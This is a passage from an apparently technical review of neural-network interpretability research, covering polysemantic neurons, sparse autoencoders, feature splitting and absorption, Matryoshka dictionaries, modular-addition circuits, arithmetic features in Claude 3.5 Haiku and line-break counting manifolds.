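Both methods require someone to decide in advance how many meanings to look for. *DUNE* combines the two approaches and avoids this choice. It groups contributions with HDBSCAN, which finds dense clusters and can return any number of them. It then builds new weights for each concept from the typical contributions in its cluster.

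*SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also determines the number of clusters automatically for each neuron. It works on both convolutional networks and transformers because it doesn't depend on architecture-specific rules for passing contributions back through the network. Lee and colleagues call their study the first systematic comparison of polysemanticity in the two. They examine how polysemanticity varies with depth and architecture, and report that it forms through distinct computational pathways.

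An automatic method still depends on its settings. HDBSCAN, for example, has a minimum cluster size. Foote's neuron has a common behaviour and a rare one, and HDBSCAN could miss the rare one if that minimum is too high.

Researchers often take the texts that activate a unit in a language model and group them by meaning. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, uses a separate language model to represent their meaning, and sorts them into five groups with k-means. *NeuronScope* (2026) divides the texts into segments before grouping them. For a neuron in the fifth layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the segments formed several well-separated clusters.

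Finding clusters of meaning in the texts that activate a neuron is weaker evidence of polysemanticity than finding clusters of contributions. Almost any varied collection of texts will form groups by topic, whether or not the neuron treats those topics differently. For example, a neuron that detects closing quotation marks might fire on both news reports and novels, and a model that groups texts by meaning would probably separate the two.

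Other researchers try to score how polysemantic a neuron is. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) combines three checks for vision models: whether a neuron's top image patches form separate clusters, whether the clusters match different class labels, and whether CLIP can give each cluster a distinct description. Gupta and Kumar's *DPMI* combines the number of clusters with the distance between them. On a small artificial benchmark, its score did better than seven alternatives, with a rank correlation of 0.755 with the correct answers, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

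### Learning new directions

Splitting neurons one at a time leaves a feature in fragments when it is spread over many of them. For example, splitting each of the dog detectors that carry InceptionV1's car signal would give a separate fragment of the car feature from each detector, and someone would still have to work out that the fragments belong together. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for the common direction across the neurons.

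For an activation vector x, a typical sparse autoencoder computes the activation fᵢ of each dictionary entry i, and from the entries' directions dᵢ the reconstruction x̂:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training minimises the objective given earlier, except that the penalty now multiplies each activation by the length of its direction:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

If the penalty ignored that length, training could reduce it without changing the reconstruction by making every fᵢ smaller and every dᵢ longer.

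The example with three features shows why the penalty helps. When only the second feature is active, the two neurons have activations of −0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary that contains d₂ can rebuild these activations with one entry, at a penalty of λ. A dictionary whose entries point in both directions along each neuron axis can rebuild them equally well with two entries, but the penalty is (0.5 + 0.87)λ = 1.37λ. Training therefore favours the three original directions, even though there are more of them than neurons.

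The same arithmetic can also lead training to add an entry that doesn't correspond to any single feature. When the first two features are active together, their sum also has length 1. Describing it with two entries incurs a penalty of 2, while an entry reserved for the combination incurs a penalty of only 1. Training may therefore add that entry if the dictionary has room and the combination is common.

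Foote points out that the objective doesn't directly penalise an entry for having several meanings. He added a term that does, and tested it on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The entries became more specific, but replacing the network's activations with the new version's reconstruction reduced its accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the ordinary version.

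### The missing curve detectors

Vision models are a good test for sparse autoencoders because researchers already know a lot about some of their neurons. If layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 has more curve detectors hidden in superposition, a sparse autoencoder should find them at orientations between those of the known ones.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers, using activations from 10 positions in each ImageNet image. For the layer mixed3b, the dictionary had eight times as many entries as the activations had dimensions. InceptionV1 divides this layer into branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton used only the 5 × 5 branch, which contains most of the curve detectors.

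Gorton then showed the learned features artificial curves of various orientations and radii, the same test that Cammarata and colleagues had used on the neurons. Some features closely matched known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at orientations that no neuron responds to, filling several of the gaps.

The layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations. One of them, neuron 359, contributed mainly to three learned features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, and the third was another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger values of λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the double curve feature fell and those of the two single curve features rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also shows that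 the learned features depend partly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

Other neurons decomposed in similar ways. Neuron 44 in layer conv2d1 had been impossible to classify, and its learned features respond to brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrasts, and edges. A neuron in mixed3b that responds most strongly to boundaries with fur on one side yielded one feature for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur. This second decomposition refines a group of related meanings more than it separates unrelated ones.

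Gorton presents these as examples and does not try to show how typical they are. She had also expected each feature to stay within one branch of the network, but later experiments showed that many are spread across branches. The curve detectors are among the most concentrated features, with up to about 80% of their positive weight in the 5 × 5 branch, so the result about them still holds. But an autoencoder trained on one branch will miss features that are spread over several.

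### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Many researchers have concluded from polysemanticity, with good reason, that neurons are the wrong units for studying language models. According to Chan, GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, or under 2%. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons can work as well as learned features for the important task of finding a small set of units that accounts for a particular behaviour.

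They mainly used a test of grammar. Llama 3.1 8B reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should prefer "have" to "has". The test has four types of sentence. For each type, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the model's units by importance, and 40 other pairs for evaluation. They kept the top units as a circuit and replaced every other unit's activation with its average. If m is how much more strongly the model favours the correct verb than the wrong one, the circuit's *faithfulness* is

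(m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every unit is set to its average activation. If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3.8 and the preference with nothing is 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also computed the same fraction after removing the circuit and keeping everything else. They call this *completeness*, and it should be close to 0.

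Two changes to earlier practice made neurons competitive. Previous comparisons had used the output that the MLP layer writes to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so its coordinates are a poor stand-in for neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also replaced the usual method for ranking units, which estimates a unit's effect by varying its activation in steps and took ten passes through the network. Their replacement, RelP, takes a single pass. It treats each nonlinear operation as linear for the current input, then multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the rate at which m changes with it.

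With both changes, a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and circuits of neurons needed to be only about as large as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. A neuron used at two positions in the sentence counts as two. Similar experiments on two of Google's Gemma models supported the result.

The researchers also traced how an instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Researchers at Anthropic had used cross-layer transcoders to find the same categories in a different model. When Arora and colleagues steered each group, five of the six changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group,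 for example, made the model name capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, steering one neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

These experiments show that a learned dictionary isn't necessary for finding small circuits, at least on these tasks. They also suggest that earlier work gave dictionaries too much credit by comparing them with the wrong set of coordinates. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new dictionary method with ordinary neurons.

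The results don't show that the neurons each have one meaning. The sentences in the grammar test follow a few templates, so most of a neuron's other meanings would never come up. In the Dallas example, the researchers selected neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, and also left out 12 neurons by hand. Even then, some of the neurons fit their groups only loosely. One neuron in the group for saying "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the Dallas group responds primarily to Houston.

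Both sides may be partly right. If features are sparse, a neuron with five meanings will usually be active for only one of them on a given input, so a researcher tracing how the model answers a single question doesn't have to consider all 25 possible connections between the meanings of two such neurons. But the same neurons may need different labels for the next question, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit of 257 neurons is already too large for a person to interpret easily.

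## Learned features that look irregular

Ideally, a sparse autoencoder learns one feature for each property. But in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), three of the 4,096 features learned from a small language model looked like duplicates. All three fired on base64, a way of writing data such as images with only letters, digits and a few symbols, and predicted similar tokens. Each also missed some base64 for no obvious reason.

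Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of several sizes on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. The dictionary with 512 entries had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three, which together covered about the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 had many more. The researchers call this *feature splitting*.

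### Three features for one kind of text

Two of the three features were fairly easy to tell apart, because one fired mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. To find out why a model would separate them, the researchers compared the tokens that each feature promotes. The two lists were nearly the same, except that the digit feature promoted digits much less. They think this comes from tokenization, which joins neighbouring digits into one token, so "89" never appears as "8" followed by "9". Even in a random string, the model can therefore predict that the token after a digit token won't be a digit.

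The third feature had no visible rule. It responded particularly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This suggested that the feature might respond to base64 that encodes ordinary text, so the researchers decoded the top examples of all three features. Base64 can only be decoded in groups of four characters, and an excerpt may start in the middle of a group, so they decoded the stretch of each excerpt that gave the most printable characters. They found readable text in the third feature's examples but in none of the examples for the other two.

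Choosing the best stretch makes accidental text easier to find, but chance is still a poor explanation. Four random base64 characters decode to three printable ones only about 5% of the time, and eight random characters decode to six printable ones about 0.3% of the time. The comparison with the other two features is also a useful control, but it covers only top examples, so it doesn't show what causes the third feature's weak activations.

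Bricken and colleagues had also suspected a bug of the opposite kind. Small dictionaries contained many features that each fired strongly on a single token every time it occurred, such as a "P" at the start of a word. It seemed odd for the model to use MLP neurons for this, since it could learn which tokens tend to follow "P" without them. In larger dictionaries, the researchers found many features for "P" in different contexts, each with different effects on the output, which the small dictionary had merged. The researchers picked out these finer features by hand rather than with a measure of similarity.

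Finer features can also make different predictions. In the smallest dictionary, one feature fires on "the" in mathematical prose and promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem". In a larger one, a feature for "the" in machine learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". The features don't form a neat tree, because some that are separate in a small dictionary merge in a larger one.

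### An S feature that misses "short"

Splitting can also cause a feature that otherwise looks reliable to miss some cases. Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. In one of them, for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 appears to detect tokens that begin with S, but Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that it doesn't fire on "short".

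The model can spell "short", and its activations contain the information that the word has an S. The researchers had trained a *linear probe* to recognise words with S, and it classified "short" correctly. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a single direction in the activations. Another learned feature, 1085, fires on variants of "short". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other words, so it adds about as much of the probe's direction as feature 6510 does on those words.

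To check that the model uses this, Chanin and colleagues prompted it to name the first letter of a word and set learned features to zero one at a time. For "short", zeroing feature 1085 had a far larger effect than zeroing any other. When they removed the S direction from feature 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This is strong evidence that the missing S was inside the feature for the word. The researchers call this *feature absorption*.

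Top examples can't reveal the problem, because every word that activates feature 6510 may well begin with S. In the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson distinguish a feature's *specificity*, which is how likely the concept is to be present when the feature fires, from its *sensitivity*, which is how likely the feature is to fire when the concept is present. Absorption lowers sensitivity but not specificity. Measuring sensitivity requires finding cases of the concept without using the feature, which is easy for first letters and hard for a vague topic. Turner and colleagues had Claude rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 snippets of text. They found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic, but weren't sure that this fully explained the gaps in sensitivity.

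### Why the sparsity penalty rewards the hole

A small example shows why training produces such features. Suppose that "begins with S" has the direction (1, 0) and everything else about the word "short" has the direction (0, 1). Ignoring its own meaning, "sun" then gives the activations (1, 0), while "short" gives (1, 1). A dictionary with two entries can rebuild both words exactly in either of these ways:

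- It can have the separate entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), and use both for "short".
- It can have the entries (1, 0) and (1, 1), and use only the second for "short". The S entry must then be silent on that word, which the autoencoder can arrange by computing its strength as ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two activations.

The penalty on each entry is its strength times the length of its direction, as before, and (1, 1) has length 1.41.

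| Word | Activations | Strengths with separate entries | Penalty | Strengths with absorption | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1.41 |

If "short" accounts for one in ten S words, absorption lowers the average penalty from 1.10 to 1.04. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so the lower penalty favors the dictionary whose S feature doesn't fire on "short".

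Chanin and colleagues prove this for any degree of absorption δ, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. Their penalty adds up the strengths without multiplying by length, and its average is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability that both properties are present and p₁₀ the probability that only the general one is. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises, provided the specific property sometimes occurs.

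The saving depends on "short" always beginning with S. If its other meaning could occur alone, as (0, 1), the entry (1, 1) would reconstruct it badly. In tests on artificial data made from four features, the autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one could occur only together with another, the entry for the more general feature stopped activating whenever the specific one was present. When the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, absorption was only partial, and the general feature's strength fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest entries, with no penalty on strength, also showed absorption. In these autoencoders, describing "short" with one entry leaves room for another entry to describe something else.

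### How often it happens

To measure absorption in language models, Chanin and colleagues used first letters throughout:

1. Train a probe for each letter and find the learned feature, or small group of features, that best detects it.
2. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of those features fires.
3. Count an absorption if one other feature has by far the largest effect on the model's answer and its direction points partly the same way as the probe's.
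4. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

The first step allows for a group of features, which keeps ordinary splitting out of the count. For example, one autoencoder had separate features for words with a capital L and words with a small l. Combining the two gives a detector for the letter.

The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope, with roughly 16,000 or 65,000 entries, and some they had trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in autoencoders with more entries and in those that used fewer entries at a time. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. They could measure it only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that layer the model moves information about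 the first letter to the position where it will give its answer.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report absorption at layer 12 of the same model, using tests based on those of Chanin and colleagues. A standard autoencoder with 65,536 entries, an average of 40 of them active per token, had an absorption rate of 0.49, or about half of the cases in which the probe finds the letter.

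First letters may be an extreme case, since every word has exactly one and the word always determines it. Absorption may affect looser concepts less. But Chanin and colleagues think their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where several features together absorb the general one or where the general feature still fires weakly. Adjusting the sparsity doesn't remove the problem. Letter features tended to miss many words in autoencoders with few active entries and to fire on the wrong words in those with many, and none matched the probes. Chanin and colleagues point out that this matters for anyone who wants to use a learned feature to monitor a model for bias or deception, where an unnoticed failure to fire could be harmful.

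### Nested dictionaries and other remedies

Bussmann and colleagues change what training rewards. Their *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. In their main experiment the smallest consisted of the first 2,048 entries, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. Each has to rebuild the activations without help from the entries outside it, so training minimises

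Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m entries. A separate rule limits how many entries are active.

In the example above, suppose the S entry belongs to the smallest dictionary and the entry for "short" comes later. If the S entry is inactive on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If the S entry is active, the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the error is 1. Training therefore favors keeping the S entry active, and the later entry then only has to add (0, 1).

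The results for Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active entries per token, were:

| | Standard autoencoder | Nested autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of features per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Share of the variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested version had slightly worse reconstruction and took about 50% longer to train. But it did better than the standard version when the researchers removed the learned features for one concept and checked whether classifiers for other concepts still worked. A language model could predict when features would fire about equally well for both versions, so the nested version's advantage isn't that each feature is easier to describe.

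Bussmann and colleagues also give an example that doesn't involve spelling. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 entries had a feature for words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 entries, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily", because that name had its own feature. A nested dictionary of 25,000 entries had a feature for the name and a general feature that still fired on it.

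The drop in absorption is impressive, and the example makes it likely that the benefit extends beyond first letters. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, nested dictionaries do best when a moderate number of entries are active. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that nested dictionaries substantially reduce absorption and splitting but argues that they don't fully solve the problems of sparse autoencoders.

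Two proposals keep a single dictionary. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the usual penalty, which treats each input separately, so nothing stops training from describing the S in "short" and the S in "sun" with different entries. It adds a term, computed over a whole batch of inputs, that encourages a consistent choice, and reports less splitting and absorption without a worse reconstruction. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead disrupts co-occurrence patterns in text, and reports less absorption in Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. That fits the experiment with artificial data, where absorption weakened once the specific feature sometimes occurred alone.

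### Is there a correct set of features?

All these remedies assume that "begins with S" and "short" are the features a dictionary should contain. This is reasonable for first letters, since a probe can find the letter and the model uses it. In general, though, nobody has a list of the right features to compare a dictionary with.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of features, many of them clustered in similar directions. A smaller dictionary would describe the same features more coarsely, so its exact size would matter less than it seems. If so, feature splitting brings researchers closer to the model's real features.

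Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that larger dictionaries often move away from the features the network itself uses. They imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six entries, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, and describe a blue square with one entry instead of two. This description would be sparser but contain no new information, and it would hide that the network represents colour and shape separately.

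They call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. To test completeness, they added learned features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improves, the feature contains information the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the combined dictionary counts some information twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used the similarity between directions to predict whether adding a feature would improve the reconstruction or make it worse.

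Small dictionaries can leave out features that larger ones contain. For GPT-2 small, 657 of the features in a 1,536-feature dictionary had no close match in a 768-feature one. One of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the larger dictionary's error was 0.29 higher than usual and the smaller one's was 0.59 higher, as one would expect if the smaller dictionary had no feature for the phrase.

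The researchers tested whether features can be divided into simpler ones by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries and used about four to describe each direction. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things and words that begin with a capital E, among others. The capital E entry would be expected if the Einstein feature had absorbed a feature for its first letter. Many of the second autoencoder's entries resembled features from small dictionaries. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

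This shows that many features in large dictionaries share parts, but it is weaker evidence that they are *only* combinations of those parts. The second autoencoder explained just 55% of the variation in the directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. The researchers also chose its size and trained it to be sparse, so there is no more reason to think its entries are indivisible than those of the first autoencoder.

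The base64 features don't settle the dispute either. The digit feature could be a combination of "base64" and "single digit", since a digit token also helps predict the next token in other text. It is harder to think of simpler features that would combine into "base64 that encodes text". One way to decide such cases would be to check whether the model does anything with the specific feature that it wouldn't do with its parts.

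A dictionary may never capture all of a model's features. Olah, in the same *Circuits Updates*, describes a dictionary of 13 million features learned from a Claude model. It had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model also has information about individual coffee shops and street corners there. He estimates that covering them would take at least a hundred times as many features. Barez and colleagues also list as a known problem that learned features can change with the random starting point of training, so a dictionary may not be unique.

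Leask and colleagues studied only two models and no very large dictionaries, and they are uncertain whether a canonical set of features exists. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Nested dictionaries make this easier by offering several sizes at once, although the researcher still has to choose those sizes.

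## Units that become regular when the inputs are reordered

A unit can follow a simple rule and still look erratic because someone has listed its inputs in an unhelpful order. Imagine a unit whose input is a whole number a from 0 to 6 and whose activation is

cos(2π · 3a / 7)

| Input a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 | −0.90 |

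The activation zigzags as a increases. If a ReLU follows, the unit fires only on 0, 2 and 5, and someone who saw only those three numbers would struggle to say what they have in common.

A cosine repeats after every full turn, so the activation depends only on the remainder that 3a leaves after division by 7, written 3a mod 7. Sorting the inputs by that remainder gives one smooth wave:

| 3a mod 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
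|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input a | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Activation | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

The last column joins up with the first, so 2, 0 and 5 are now neighbours.

A smooth plot proves nothing by itself, because sorting the inputs by activation makes any list of activations look smooth. The order above is more convincing because, out of the 5,040 possible orders of seven inputs, it comes from a short list that doesn't depend on the activations. Multiplying a by 1, 2 or 3 gives three different waves, and multiplying by 4, 5 or 6 repeats them. A good fit could still be luck with only seven inputs, but with 113 inputs, a neuron with no periodic rule would be very unlikely to match any of the 56 such waves closely.

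### Adding on a circle of 113 numbers

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found neurons of this kind in a small transformer. They trained it to add modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 when the total is 113 or more, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had one layer with 512 MLP neurons, and it saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers during training. It first memorised those pairs. After around 10,000 passes through them, it began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly, a delayed improvement that researchers call *grokking*. Memorising the training pairs can't explain correct answers to new ones, so the network must have learned some rule.

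Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule from the weights. It treats the numbers as positions on a circle:

1. The network turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and k, the *frequency*, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
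3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals 1 when c is correct.
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies.

The last step matters because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. In the small example with seven numbers and frequency 3, the sum 2 + 4 gives the answer 6 a score of 1, but the answers 1 and 4 each score 0.62. Adding the scores for frequency 1 raises the correct answer's score to 2 and lowers the other two scores to 0.40. With 113 numbers and one frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answers get more than 0.998.

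The researchers exposed this structure with a *Fourier transform*, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the size of each wave. This effectively tests all 56 useful orders at once. Most lists require most of the waves, but the network's embedding, the table of vectors that represent the input numbers, required only six. Later parts of the network used five of those six, at frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

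The neurons were similarly regular. For 433 of the 512, waves at a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activation over all pairs of inputs. Their output weights matched these frequencies. The 44 neurons with frequency 14, for example, affected the scores of the possible answers almost entirely through waves of that frequency. This is good evidence that the researchers didn't impose the order, since the rest of the network used the periodic pattern they found in the neurons' responses.

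Nanda and colleagues then changed the network to check whether it relies on these waves. The ten directions in the table carry the sine and cosine for each of the five frequencies.

| Change to the network | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted waves | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
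| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the network does worse than guessing without the ten directions. Keeping only these directions halves the loss, presumably because the rest was mostly interference.

This success depends on the task having an obvious set of inputs and a known mathematical structure. Nanda and colleagues say the analysis took a lot of manual effort on a small network that solves its task with one circuit. *A Toy Model of Universality (2023)*, a follow-up on other kinds of arithmetic, points out that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition.

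Researchers can also disagree about the algorithm after finding the right order for the neurons. Zhong and colleagues found that, with different training settings, a network could average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. Researchers call the averaging version the "pizza" and the angle-adding version the "clock".

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both are versions of one algorithm. They make the reordering systematic by choosing a step size d so that d times the neuron's frequency leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by the modulus. In the example with seven numbers, the frequency is 3 and d is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. Counting in fives from 0, modulo 7, gives the order in the second table. After this "remapping",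 neurons from clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention look alike.

Remapping also lets us describe what such a neuron detects. With 66 numbers and frequency 11, a neuron's response depends only on the remainder after division by 6, and it fires when that remainder is 5, 0 or 1. With 67 numbers, no exact remainder rule applies, but a neuron with the same frequency fires most strongly on numbers a few steps of 6 apart on the circle, such as 61, 0 and 6. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. The set {2, 0, 5} from the first example is also an approximate coset, with steps of 5.

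McCracken and colleagues also prove that, for neurons that follow perfect waves, the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained fit this well. Their claim that all these networks share an algorithm is harder to assess, because it depends on how much detail one leaves out. They accept that clock and pizza circuits can compute their features very differently. Luck may partly determine which frequencies a network ends up with. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition (2026)* attributes their emergence to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which parts of the random starting weights happen to have a head start.

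### Sums on a grid

A language model meets numbers in all sorts of text, so a researcher has to choose a set of inputs before putting them in order. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They recorded each learned feature's activation at the equals sign and plotted it on a grid, with one number along each side. In these *operand plots*, different rules produce different shapes:

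- A feature that depends only on the sum forms diagonal lines, because the sum stays the same along a diagonal.
- A feature that depends on only one of the numbers forms horizontal or vertical lines.
- A feature that needs one number to end in 6 and the other in 9 forms a lattice of points ten apart. It covers 200 of the 10,000 prompts, 100 for each order of the two digits.

The researchers combined these plots with an *attribution graph*, a diagram showing which learned features are active on one prompt and how much each contributes to later features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one from a cross-layer transcoder. Each connection's value is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by its virtual weight to the later feature. The virtual weight is the combined strength of the linear paths between the two features.

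For 36 + 59, the graph shows two parallel routes. One estimates roughly how large the answer is and leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit through the feature for 6 and 9, which acts like an entry in a memorised addition table, and leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two routes favour 95.

In ordinary text, the same feature seemed to have little to do with sums. It fired in a table of astronomical measurements, in a monthly budget, and in the citations of academic articles. One citation listed the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, a page number and the year 1995. It contained no addition problem, and none of its numbers ended in 9.

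This happens because a language model has to predict the year, which for a journal with one volume a year is the volume number plus the year before the journal's first volume. For *Polymer* that earlier year is 1959, and 36 + 1959 = 1995. The attribution graph for this citation contained five features also seen in the plain sums. It also contained features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years that end in 0, which could supply the number to add to the volume number. The other texts fit the same rule. In the astronomical table, one measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number should be about 45.

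To test this, the researchers suppressed the feature for 6 and 9 while the model was predicting the year. The feature had little direct effect on the output, but suppressing it weakened the later features for the sum enough to change the prediction. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This fits the explanation, because the last digit of 9 + 9 is 8. It would be hard to account for if the feature only responded to citations.

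The experiment doesn't explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition, or how it selects the numbers to add. Attribution graphs leave out part of that process because Ameisen and colleagues hold attention fixed when they build them. A graph can therefore show what information moved between words but not why. It also describes a replacement for the model's MLP layers, and the replacement may work differently from the originals, so interventions like the one on the *Polymer* citation are an important check.

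### Where a line should end

Many documents in a language model's training data have lines of limited width, so the model has to learn when to predict a line break. But the tokens it receives don't come with character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks without them.

The researchers first found dozens of learned features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, but reading the texts that activated them didn't make clear how they differed. So they took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then sorted the tokens by the number of characters since the last break. Ten features had smooth, hill-shaped tuning curves over this count, largely regardless of the words in the text. For example, one fired when the count was between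 about 35 and 55, and another between about 45 and 65.

*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a replication in open models, also found hill-shaped responses to position. It reports that automatically generated labels often miss what these features do in counting. A label based on the words in a feature's top examples would miss a rule about how far those words are from the left margin.

The ten features cover the range of counts much as the curve detectors cover the range of orientations. Usually two of the ten are active at a time, and their relative strength gives a more precise count than either could alone. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues found similar families of features in vision transformers, for the angles of curves and for positions in the image.

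Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the residual stream for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among them. Researchers call a smooth curve or surface like this a *manifold*. Reconstructing the averages from only the ten features gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks.

The model represents the count along a curve that bends through several dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while their activations stay similar in size. A linear probe for the count also works well, but 150 evenly spaced points on a straight line would either lie very close together or need activations that vary greatly in size.

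This bending produces weak extra responses that could look like a second meaning. Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each count. Each probe responded most strongly near its own count, less a little further away, and then slightly more again beyond that, a pattern they call *ringing*. Ringing appears in a simple mathematical model whenever many points have to resemble their neighbours and fit into few dimensions, so a weak response to a distant count doesn't necessarily mean that the language model treats the two counts alike.

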